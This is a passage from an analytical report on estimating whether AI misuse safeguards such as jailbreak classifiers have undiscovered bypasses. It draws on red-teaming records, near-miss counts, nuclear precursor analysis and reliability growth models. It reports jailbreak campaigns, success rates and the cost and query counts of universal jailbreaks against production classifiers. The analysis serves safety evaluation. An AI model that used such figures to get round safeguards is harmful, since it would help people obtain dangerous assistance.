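claims made for the exceptions have mostly been narrow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the record of image defences and lists two kinds that survived adaptive testing. Adversarial training holds up in experiments, but it works poorly for large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack. Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but typically only for changes too small for a person to see. A similar guarantee is hard to write for a misuse safeguard because nobody has a mathematical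 definition of a harmful request.

Vassilev (2025) goes further in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, arguing that a bypass always exists. He is a scientist at NIST, the US government's standards institute, which publicised the result in June 2026 after it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. If he is right, the prior probability of a bypass is 100%, and red teaming that finds no bypass cannot lower it.

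His proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The proof concerns the statement that every program able to print a given prompt is more than n bits long. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but a policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

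Suppose that a checker could verify a proof that no program shorter than n bits can print a particular prompt. A program could go through all the prompts and all the possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and then print that prompt. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large n the program would be shorter than n bits. It would then print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify such a statement for a large n, even though the statement is often true. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

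The theorem alone doesn't support that conclusion. The checker can't verify a fact about the length of programs, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing that fact. The policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof. A filter that refused every input would have no bypass, yet the theorem would apply to it too. The argument also needs the premise that any filter permissive enough to be useful will let some harmful request through. Vassilev's evidence for this premise is the ambiguity of language. A question about how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief. This ambiguity is a good reason to expect bypasses, but it isn't a mathematical proof that they exist.

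Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. He points out that the proof gives attackers no method for bypassing a safeguard, and he told NIST that the goal should be to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

### Did the attackers choose easy targets?

Researchers choose which defences to attack, and a paper that breaks 12 of 12 is easier to publish than one that fails against half of them. Suppose half of all published defences have a bypass, and researchers are ten times as likely to select one of these as one of the others. About 91% of the defences they select would then have a bypass, and there would be a 32% chance that all 12 defences in a sample had one. If researchers selected defences at random, that chance would be 1 in 4,096.

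The surveys differ in how much room they left for researchers to pass over defences that looked difficult. Carlini and Wagner took the earliest papers, whatever they proposed. Tramèr and colleagues required that a defence had been accepted at one of three conferences and clearly illustrated some idea. They also state that they published the results for every defence they had initially selected. "A wide range of techniques" and "a representative and practical subset" are looser criteria that would allow a researcher to leave out a difficult defence. Derya and Sunar studied a single defence, so their result is almost no evidence of how often defences fail.

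Athalye and colleagues came closest to a full count, and theirs is the only survey in the table in which some defences weren't broken. They left out two defences with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed to work only against attackers who can't see inside the system. If all three count as unbroken, 7 of that conference's 12 defences were broken, and Laplace's rule gives 57% instead of 73%.

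But "unbroken" here means that a defence performed about as well as its designers had claimed. Under attack, the classifier with adversarial training labelled only 47% of the images correctly, and the other unbroken defence only 15%. All nine defences therefore failed against at least some attacks, so selection better explains why so many claims were false than why so many defences had some weakness.

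The 12 results aren't independent either, since one team broke all the defences with a few general methods, and three of the four filters are small classifiers built in similar ways. Counting each of the four approaches as one case reduces the record to 4 of 4 and lowers the prior to 5/6, or 83%.

### Prototypes and production systems

Most defences in the record are research prototypes. Only one of the 12, Google's Model Armor, is a proprietary commercial product, and the attack on it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Companies can also monitor traffic and ban accounts, while an academic defence usually has to stop each attack without those measures. AISI notes that on an ordinary account, the repeated flags its automated attack triggered would probably have led to a ban.

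Production systems also have a disadvantage, because paying customers won't accept frequent refusals. McKenzie and colleagues let their layered system refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high, and their attack still succeeded on most of the dangerous requests. The safeguard on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, although the mix of requests was different from theirs.

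AISI's record is the most relevant one for a production system, and it has no exceptions either. But its statement doesn't include the number of models tested or how many of the jailbreaks were universal. If AISI had tested 30 models, Laplace's rule would give a prior of 31/32, or 97%, and a clean campaign with 90% sensitivity would leave a 76% chance that a bypass exists. With 100 models, the prior would rise only to 99%, but the odds would more than triple, and the chance of a bypass after the same clean campaign would be 91%.

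### What "broken" covers

"Broken" can mean that an attack works nearly every time or that it works slightly more often than the designers claimed. Tramèr and colleagues say they wanted to show that the original tests had been inadequate, not to reduce each classifier's accuracy to zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their results for published jailbreak defences come from a harder test than the designers had set and are "not a correction of the original papers".

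This matters when the red-teaming campaign that found no bypass was looking for universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's threshold is success on more than three quarters of dangerous requests, so 71% would fall short and 30.7% would fall far short. Even 100% isn't enough if the attacker needed a new input for each request. A developer who uses 13/14 as the prior probability of a universal jailbreak is therefore using the record of one kind of event to predict a rarer kind.

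The record of Anthropic's classifiers is a closer match. Testers inside or outside the company's programme found universal jailbreaks for all three systems that came before the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance that this one has a universal jailbreak too. The three earlier systems share a developer and much of their design, so they may provide less evidence than three independent cases would. But they resemble the safeguard in question far more than a prompt injection filter does.

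### Does rising effort weaken the record?

AISI says that some of the best safeguards now take more time, effort and expertise to break. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce AISI's automated method, even with AISI's help.

Defences from the same period also vary widely in how hard they are to break. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent broke 75% of image defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Today's agents would probably do better, but the difference between the two sets shows how poorly success on easy targets predicts success on hard ones.

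The older record should count for less when estimating the rate of bypasses per attempt. Whether it should also count for less when estimating the chance that a bypass exists is less clear, because a campaign is more likely to miss the bypasses of a safeguard that is harder to break. A clean result can therefore give the developer less reason to think that a better safeguard has no bypass. For example, if a campaign had a sensitivity of 90% against last year's safeguards but only 50% against this year's, a clean result would have lowered the probability of a bypass from 13/14 to 57% last year, but would lower it only to 87% now.

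### How much the reference class changes

The table shows the prior that Laplace's rule gives for each of several reference classes, and the result of updating it on one red-teaming campaign that finds no bypass. Zhan et al. and Nasr et al. appear to have tested two of the same defences, a commercial detector and repeating the user's request, so together they cover 18 defences instead of 20.

| Reference class | Broken | Prior probability of a bypass | After a clean campaign, 90% sensitivity | After a clean campaign, 99% sensitivity |
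|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both language-model surveys | 18 of 18 | 95% | 66% | 16% |
| Nasr and colleagues, all defences | 12 of 12 | 93% | 57% | 12% |
| The same, with each approach counted once | 4 of 4 | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Anthropic's three earlier classifier systems | 3 of 3 | 80% | 29% | 4% |
| Nasr and colleagues, jailbreak defences only | 2 of 2 | 75% | 23% | 3% |
| ICLR 2018 defences | 7 of 9 | 73% | 21% | 3% |
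| ICLR 2018, with the three omitted ones counted as unbroken | 7 of 12 | 57% | 12% | 1% |
| No record, even odds | – | 50% | 9% | 1% |

With 90% sensitivity, the chance of a bypass ranges from 9% to 66%, depending on the reference class. With 99% sensitivity, it is 16% or less for every class, so a developer who can demonstrate very high sensitivity doesn't need to settle which class is right.

The prior is 75% for the jailbreak defences and 93% for the full set, even though no jailbreak defence survived. The 75% is lower only because Laplace's rule stays close to 50% when it has few cases. A developer could exploit this by defining the class so narrowly that it had almost no history, for example "layered classifiers released since the summer". With no cases, the rule gives 50%, the most favourable prior in the table. A fairer method would use the broad record as the starting point for a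 narrow class, then adjust it as cases from that class accumulate.

If the question is only whether any bypass exists, even the 93% may be too low. The nine defences from 2018 all had weaknesses, AISI reports no exceptions among production models, and developers say that no safeguard is perfectly robust. The lower figures in the table make more sense as priors for a bypass that is harder to achieve, such as a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to every target question.

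### What the record leaves out

None of these classes counts attempts. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Their 90% is the share of test cases in which the attack eventually worked, so it isn't the probability that a single query bypasses a defence.

A defence can count as broken whether it was bypassed on the first day or after months of work. AISI's automated method found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5's input classifier after about 800,000 queries, which cost about $210, not counting the research behind the method.

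How far a clean campaign lowers the 13/14 also depends on the missing rate. If the 198,000 attempts on the Sonnet 4.5 safeguard were independent, they would lower the 13/14 to nearly zero for a bypass that works once in 10,000 attempts, but only to 64% for one that works once in 100,000 and 91% for one that works once in a million.

A developer who cares about attackers with a limited budget could use past campaigns as the reference class instead of past defences. Of the seven campaigns against Anthropic's safeguards with published counts, three found a universal jailbreak. Laplace's rule gives a 44% chance that another such campaign would find one, about half the 93% chance that a bypass exists at all. The 44% is only a rough starting point because the seven campaigns differed in length, reward and definition of a universal jailbreak, but it is based on what people achieved with a known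 amount of effort.

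## What do partial jailbreaks say about the chance of a full one?

In red teaming of Claude Sonnet 4.5's safeguard, no attack got detailed answers to all eight target questions, but one got answers to six or seven. The zero-failure bound ignores this partial success, so after 198,000 attempts without a full bypass, it is 15 in a million whether the best attack got seven answers or none. A developer who knows how often attacks that get this far go on to get all eight answers can estimate the chance of a full bypass more directly.

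### Splitting a rare event into stages

If a rare event can happen only after a more common one, its probability is a product:

P(full bypass) = P(near miss or better) × P(full bypass, given a near miss or better)

Nuclear engineers have long used this approach, because severe damage to a reactor's core is too rare to count. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes a programme that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. In the first study, reviewers searched about 19,400 incident reports and found 169 precursors, events that could have led to core damage. For each one, analysts used an event tree, a diagram of what else would have had to go wrong, and multiplied the failure probabilities along its branches.

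Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power. If the backup generators then fail 1 time in 100, and operators fail to restore power in time in 1 of 10 of those cases, the chance of core damage given the power loss is 1 in 1,000. Adding up these conditional probabilities across incidents and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives an accident rate. For 1969 to 1979, analysts estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. They could estimate the individual failure rates from plant records because generators fail far more often than reactors suffer core damage.

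Multilevel splitting does the same thing with simulations. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. The tester scores every simulated input by how close it comes to the rare event and sets a first level that, say, a tenth of the inputs reach. At each level, the tester discards the inputs that fall short, makes varied copies of the others, and measures what share of the copies reach the next level. Six levels with a 10% pass rate each correspond to a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 inputs per level, the tester needs about 6,000 inputs, whereas ordinary sampling would need a million to expect one success.

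When ordinary sampling finds nothing, it can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used splitting to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular word when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting on the models' internal activity reduced that problem, but it requires sampling from an approximation of that activity, which can bias the result.

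### From one near miss to 1.3 in a million

Cunningham and colleagues counted both stages in their campaigns against three earlier systems. Red teamers found 20 high-risk vulnerabilities (more than five questions answered), and five of the 20 answered all eight. Against the Sonnet 4.5 safeguard they found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The staged estimate of the chance of a full bypass per attempt is therefore

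1/198,000 × 5/20 = 1.3 in a million

At that rate, a second campaign of the same size would have a 22% chance of finding an attack that gets the model to answer every question, and a campaign of a million attempts would have a 72% chance.

One way to check the method is to treat each earlier system's full bypasses as unknown and estimate them from its near misses and the ratio in the other two.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight | Observed rate of full bypasses, per million | Staged estimate, per million |
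|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-generation classifiers | 13 | 4 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Classifier reading question and answer together | 2 | 1 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Production system on Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |

For the first two systems, the staged estimate is a little under half the observed rate. For the two-stage system, it implies 1.7 full bypasses, but the campaign found none. These results are reasonable for such small counts, but they don't show that the method is accurate to within a factor of two.

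The estimate of 1.3 in a million is a best guess and the bound of 15 in a million is an upper limit, so they aren't directly comparable. The exact 95% interval is 0.13 to 28 in a million for one event in 198,000 attempts, and 8.7% to 49% for 5 of 20. Multiplying the lower limits together and the upper limits together gives a range of 0.01 to 14 in a million. If the ratio carries over, we can be at least 95% confident that the true rate is below 14 in a million, which is hardly better than the developer's existing bound of 15.

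That calculation is cautious because it allows for both stages being at their worst together. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior for each stage gives a 95% limit of about 7 in a million, half the limit it would give without the near miss. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the first stage, where the estimate is based on a single event. Even if the 25% were exactly right, the classical 95% limit would be 6 in a million. At 7 in a million, another campaign of the same size would still have about a three in four chance of finding a full bypass.

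### Does the 25% apply to this system?

Every attack that gets eight questions answered also gets more than five answered. The multiplication is therefore valid by definition when both numbers come from the same safeguard and attackers, but the 25% comes from other safeguards.

The three earlier ratios were 4 of 13, 1 of 2 and 0 of 5. If the true ratio were 25% for all three systems, there would be a 24% chance that none of five high-risk vulnerabilities was a full bypass. The counts are therefore compatible with a constant ratio, but also with ratios that differ a lot.

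When the organisers replaced half of the questions for the two-stage and production systems, they also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for attacks that answered fewer questions. This should have raised the ratio, because participants had less reason to report a partial success and more reason to keep working on it. Instead, the ratio fell from 5 of 15 under the old rules to 0 of 6 under the new ones. Chance alone would put all five full bypasses in the older group about 15% of the time, so it may explain the fall. But a developer who relied only on the newer campaigns would have a ratio of zero, and would again face the problem of treating an observed zero as the true rate.

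The ratio also depends on who is attacking. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, so its 0 of 5 applies only to the bounty participants. A more skilled group might turn a much larger share of near misses into full bypasses.

Nuclear analysts have better data on near misses than AI red teamers do. American plants must report safety failures by law, and resident inspectors would notice if they didn't. No law requires red teamers to report a method that gets a model to answer four questions. Even with the better data, Sattison warns against using the programme's reports to infer trends in overall risk, because the criteria for choosing precursors and the models used to calculate probabilities changed so much over the years.

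The number of answered questions also may not measure progress well. The ideal score would be the probability of reaching the rare event from the current position, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that at the start this score is the unknown probability itself, so anyone who could calculate it would not need stages. Counting answered questions is a practical substitute, but it can mislead if the classifier barely guards the first six questions, since an attack that answers those may not work on the other two.

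A simple count of near misses can mislead as well. According to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), American nuclear plants had 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried nearly 70 times the risk of each of the others. Similarly, an attack that gets seven questions answered could matter more than dozens that get two answered.

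### Did the safeguard hold, or was the attacker close?

People can read the same near miss in opposite ways. In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power. It shut down automatically, and the emergency generators and feedwater pumps started. A plant manager could call this proof that the backups work, while a critic could say that only the backups prevented an accident. Both would be right, but Hunter puts the chance of core damage in that event at 4 in a million, which favours the manager's view.

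For a safeguard, the corresponding number is the chance that someone with a near miss can extend it to a full bypass. If that chance is 1%, some part of the safeguard held, but if it is 80%, the attacker was close and probably ran out of time or interest. The Sonnet 4.5 campaign doesn't show which is the case, because it produced one near miss that went no further, and zero successes in one trial only puts an upper bound of 95% on the chance. UK AISI's partial success against Claude Fable 5 can also be read either way.

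A developer could learn more from records it probably already has, especially a list of the questions each attack failed to answer. The campaign's rules asked for a single strategy, but a real attacker can use a different one for each question. Suppose that each of the five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system left two of the eight questions unanswered. If each attack's two were random and independent, any pair of attacks would have a 54% chance of answering all eight between them, and all five together would almost certainly do so. If every attack failed on the same two, no combination would answer all eight, and the safeguard would have held on those topics. Cunningham and colleagues give the number of questions answered, but not which ones.

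The scores of the failed answers would also help. A response with 45% of an unprotected model's detail falls just short of the 50% threshold, while a flat refusal falls far short. The level of detail required can also determine whether there are any near misses. In the prototype campaign, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions when the threshold was half the detail. No red teamer did so when Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to an unprotected model's.

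What the finder did next also matters. The attack on the Sonnet 4.5 safeguard took 30 hours to develop. If its finder then spent another 60 hours on the remaining questions without making progress, that would be some evidence that the safeguard held. If the finder submitted the attack immediately to collect the reward, the lack of a full jailbreak would be very little evidence.

The most direct test would restart from the near miss, as in multilevel splitting. A developer could keep an unpatched copy of the system, give the attack to 20 new red teamers who work separately, and count how many extend it to all eight questions. If none did, the upper bound on each person's chance of extending it would be 14%. If ten did, the near miss would have been a serious warning. This would measure the second stage on the actual system, so the developer wouldn't have to rely on a ratio from older systems.

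### Near misses and the belief that no bypass exists

One confirmed partial jailbreak disproves the claim that nothing gets past the safeguard. It raises the chance that a universal jailbreak exists only if partial jailbreaks are more common for safeguards that have a universal jailbreak than for those that don't.

Take someone who starts out 7% confident that no universal jailbreak exists. A campaign with 90% sensitivity that finds none raises this to 43%. Now suppose that, among campaigns that find no universal jailbreak, 60% produce a near miss if one exists and 20% do if none exists. The 43% then splits into two cases:

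| Result of a campaign that finds no universal jailbreak | Probability that none exists |
|---|---|
| No near miss | 60% |
| A near miss | 20% |

In this example, the near miss removes most of the reassurance from the clean result, lowering the probability from 43% to 20%, which is still above the 7% before the campaign. If near misses were equally common in both cases, the probability would stay at 43%.

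The 60% and 20% are invented, and we can't estimate both from past systems. All three of Anthropic's earlier classifier systems had a universal jailbreak and also produced near misses. Nobody knows of a comparable system without a universal jailbreak, so we can't measure how often such a system would produce near misses. It might well produce them often, because a classifier that always blocks answers to the most dangerous questions could still let through six answers to questions closer to ordinary science.

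The staged estimate of 1.3 in a million assumes that a full bypass of the system is possible, because it comes from multiplying by ratios above zero. For someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that no full bypass exists, the estimate applies only to the 80% chance that one does.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

Testers learn more from near misses when they measure closeness on a continuous scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a given prompt draws a harmful output. A prompt that the model refused every time in testing can still have a small chance of success, and testers can often calculate that chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

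The method starts by converting each prompt's probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Testers then rank the prompts and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that near the top the share S of prompts above a score often follows a simple rule:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

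They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores, which run from the top 1% to the top 0.1% when there are 1,000 test prompts. Extending the line to the top 0.001% gives a forecast for the most dangerous prompt in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their untuned versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest success probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

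If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7 orders, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Many of these large errors were probably about tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

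A smaller and more realistic test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

All of this assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. The attackers in the experiments were programs that didn't adapt, but Jones and colleagues say that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) suggests how much the assumption matters. It applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 open models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it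 was too low by a factor of about 60.

They trace such errors partly to rare kinds of input. If one prompt in 300 is of a kind that works far better than the rest, a test of 44 prompts will usually include none of that kind, and the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary prompts. A deployment with 891 prompts will usually include at least one. No method of fitting the line can fix this if the ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones. A new jailbreak technique is a rare input of this kind, so a forecast from failed attempts is most informative about attackers who keep using the techniques already tried.

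Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until its worst failures follow the line. In their two main experiments, which used artificial tasks, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. On the toxic user prompts, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

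### When a bypass makes the answers worse

A bypass that gets the model to answer every question may still give less help than an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks of a kind that had bypassed the previous generation of classifiers. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

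Since each question has four options, guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore left the model with only about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second with about half. The loss compounds when a project needs eight correct answers in a row. If each answer were independently correct at the model's accuracy in each case, the chance of getting all eight right would be 9% with no attack, 0.3% under the second attack and 0.01% under the first. These figures probably overstate the protection, because a multiple-choice test is a rough proxy for help with a weapon, and an attacker can ask again or check an answer elsewhere.

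Multiplying the 1.3 in a million by a further factor for bad answers would be wrong without checking what the first two stages already include. The five full bypasses in the earlier campaigns had to reach half of an unprotected model's detail on every question, so the grading had already excluded attacks that ruined the answers completely. The grading does not measure how much a novice could do with answers at half detail.

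Cunningham and colleagues note that the gap between 32.3% and 49% is a warning, because attackers can probably find methods that reduce the model's ability less. Developers could track this by publishing how many attacks get the model to answer all the questions with 50%, 75% and 100% of an unprotected model's detail. Anthropic paid a bonus for responses that reached 75% in the newer campaigns, so it should have the scores.

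## Does the evidence carry over when the safeguard is patched?

Developers usually patch a safeguard when a red team finds a weakness in it. Strictly, the patch resets the number of trials to zero, because nobody has yet tried to bypass the new version. In the campaign on Claude Sonnet 4.5's safeguard, 198,000 attempts without a full bypass put an upper bound of one in 66,000 on the chance of a full bypass per attempt. If Anthropic patched that safeguard and red teamers then made 1,000 attempts without a full bypass, the bound from those attempts alone would be one in 334, about 200 times higher.

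The strict rule wastes information when a patch changes little, as when a new filter for one technique leaves the safeguard's response to most other attacks unchanged. Under the rule, a developer that retrains its classifiers every few weeks can also never collect enough trials for a low bound, even if every version is better than the last. But counting all the old trials in full ignores the chance that the patch made the safeguard worse. For example, when Anthropic trained a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 after Amazon's report, its thousands of hours of earlier testing had been on the old classifier.

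### When starting again is too lenient

Resetting n discards evidence of the failure that led to the patch, so it is less cautious than it sounds. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, which takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. If the software failed during the test, engineers would fix the fault. Some people proposed then treating the repaired software as new and repeating the same test.

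A developer that keeps repeating a test will eventually pass it, even if its patches achieve nothing. If each attempt has a 1% chance of bypassing a safeguard, the safeguard has a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 attempts. Over ten rounds of useless patches and new tests, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

Littlewood and Wright instead keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair left the failure probability unchanged. With a uniform prior, the software needs 4,602 failure-free demands to pass if it never fails, and 6,635 demands in total if it fails once. If it fails on the 1,000th demand, it therefore needs 5,635 more without failure, which is a longer test than the original. If it fails on the 4,602nd, it needs only 2,033 more, because the earlier failure-free demands still count.

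They prefer a requirement about future performance, such as 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. Under this requirement, any failure, however late, makes the next test longer than the original.

With a uniform prior, it takes 298 attempts without a bypass to be 95% confident that the probability of a bypass is below 1%, or 472 attempts if one of them produces a bypass. A team that finds a bypass on attempt 100 would then need another 372 attempts without one on the patched version, assuming the patch didn't change the probability of a bypass.

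That assumption doesn't count the repair as an improvement, because the fault may have contributed very little to the total failure rate. It also ignores the possibility of a bad repair, which Littlewood and Wright say could worsen reliability without limit. They left modelling bad repairs to later work.

### Growth curves

Reliability growth models estimate how much a system improves as engineers test and repair it. In 1964 J. T. Duane plotted the average time between failures against total test time on logarithmic scales. For many kinds of equipment, the points fell roughly on a straight line. In an example from NIST's *Duane plots*, a 1,500-hour test had eight failures, and the average time per failure rose from 33 hours at the first failure to 187 hours at the last.

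Larry Crow turned Duane's line into a probability model at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), according to ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*. The expected number of failures by time t is

N(t) = λt^β

where λ sets the scale and β the shape. If β is 1, failures arrive at a constant rate. If β is below 1, they become less frequent, and if it is above 1, they become more frequent. With a β of 0.5, four times as much testing produces only twice as many failures. The failure rate at time t is the slope of this curve:

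λβt^(β−1) = β × N(t)/t

The current rate is therefore β times the average rate so far. In NIST's example β is 0.563, so the equipment at the end of the test fails about once every 333 hours, although the average over the whole test was once every 187. NIST says that β lies between 0.4 and 0.7 in virtually all tests of this kind. (NIST itself uses the letter β for 1 minus Crow's exponent.)

The model assumes that engineers keep making improvements during the test. According to NIST's *NHPP power law*, it also assumes that a smooth curve describes the combined effect of these improvements and that the failure rate stays at its final level once the test and repairs stop. The forecast depends on the last assumption, which is also the hardest to accept for a safeguard whose attackers keep learning.

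Two models from the early 1970s describe individual repairs. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, a program starts with N faults, each of which adds the same amount φ to the failure rate. Every failure reveals one fault, and engineers remove it perfectly. After i repairs the failure rate is

φ × (N − i)

If 20 faults each add one failure per million uses, repairing five of them reduces the rate from 20 failures per million to 15, assuming that no repair can fail or do harm.

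The Littlewood–Verrall model allows for repairs that raise the failure rate. It treats the failure rate after each repair as a random draw from a gamma distribution. The distribution's average normally falls as repairs accumulate, but any single draw can be higher than the one before. An engineer using this model can therefore expect improvement over many repairs without assuming that the latest one helped.

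Military engineers also estimate how well each repair works. The Department of Defense's *MIL HDBK 189C*, a handbook on reliability growth, uses a "fix effectiveness factor", the share of a fault's failure rate that the repair removes. If a weakness lets through 10 attempts in a million, a patch with a factor of 0.8 reduces that to 2 in a million. The factor applies only to weaknesses that testers have found.

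### Four versions of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's red teaming of four classifier systems is a rare chance to try these models on a safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues report the number of high-risk vulnerabilities (those that got more than five of the eight questions answered) in each system. The last two columns show the number expected in each campaign, first if all four systems had the same rate and then under the fitted Crow-AMSAA curve.

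| System | Queries | Vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Expected at a constant rate | Expected under the growth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Production, on Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

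The rate fell by a factor of 3.7 from the first system to the last, but the counts are small. A chi-square test measures how far the counts are from those expected if the rate were constant. For each system, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The four results add to 3.9. Four systems and one estimated rate leave three degrees of freedom. If the rate were constant, chance would give a total at least this large about 27% of the time.

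The chi-square approximation is poor when expected counts are below about five, as two of these are, but an exact test avoids the problem. The first and last systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the last received 22% of their combined queries. If their rates were equal, the last system would have at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. With three times as many queries on the last system and the same observed rate, the chance of a count as low as observed would have been 2.3%.

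The evidence looks stronger if the three later systems are grouped together. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the first system had 13. If the rates were equal, the chance of the first system having 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities would be only 4.5%, or 7% if the test also counts equally improbable results in the opposite direction. But this grouping is easy to choose after seeing that the first system had the highest rate.

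Anthropic says that its newer system, which reads question and answer together, cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The observed rate did fall by that much, but if the two systems had been equally strong, the newer one would have done at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time.

All these tests treat the vulnerabilities as independent. If they tended to come in pairs, because a participant who found one attack soon submitted a variation, the chi-square total should be about half as large, and chance would produce a total at least that large 58% of the time.

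A growth curve uses the order of the systems, which the chi-square test ignores. With queries as the measure of time, the best-fitting β is 0.54, near the middle of NIST's usual range. The curve's expected counts are close to the observed ones. But the 95% interval for β runs from 0.25 to 1.00, so the counts are compatible with rapid improvement and barely compatible with no improvement (β = 1). A test of β = 1 gives a p-value of 0.05.

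Intervals are normally wide when a test has few failures. In a worked example from NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a test with ten failures gives an estimated 310 hours between failures, with an 80% interval from 158 to 549 hours.

The models also give different rates for the production system:

| Assumption | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|
| Only its own campaign is relevant | 5.1 |
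| All four systems have the same rate | 12.4 |
| Crow-AMSAA curve | 6.7 |
| Jelinski–Moranda, best fit (27 or 28 faults at the start) | 5.1 |
| Jelinski–Moranda with 200 faults at the start | 11.7 |

The Jelinski–Moranda figures assume that Anthropic perfectly repaired every vulnerability found in one campaign before the next began. The best fit implies that six or seven vulnerabilities remain after the 21 found so far. A total of 200, which would leave 179, fits the counts only slightly worse and lies within the 95% interval. The counts therefore can't show whether Anthropic has fixed most of the vulnerabilities or only a small share.

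It is also unclear what counts as a fault here. Cunningham and colleagues describe two broad classes of attack that got past the first system. If each class exploited one underlying weakness, the system's 13 vulnerabilities represent only two faults.

There were four full bypasses of the first system, one of the second and none of the last two. Fitting the same curve to these counts gives a β of 0.23 and a final rate of 0.7 in a million, compared with the zero-failure bound of 15 in a million. The estimate is based on five bypasses, and the 95% interval for β again includes 1. The fit also counts the campaign on the two-stage system as having no full bypasses, although outside experts did find universal jailbreaks of that system.

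### Why a safeguard may not follow the curve

Growth models treat any fall in the failure rate as the result of repairs. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the US military uses these models, notes that they assume design fixes are the only change between tests. Much besides the fixes changed in Anthropic's campaigns.

The classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first campaign, Claude Opus 4 in the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier. The questions and rewards also changed before the third campaign, which could have raised or lowered the rate.

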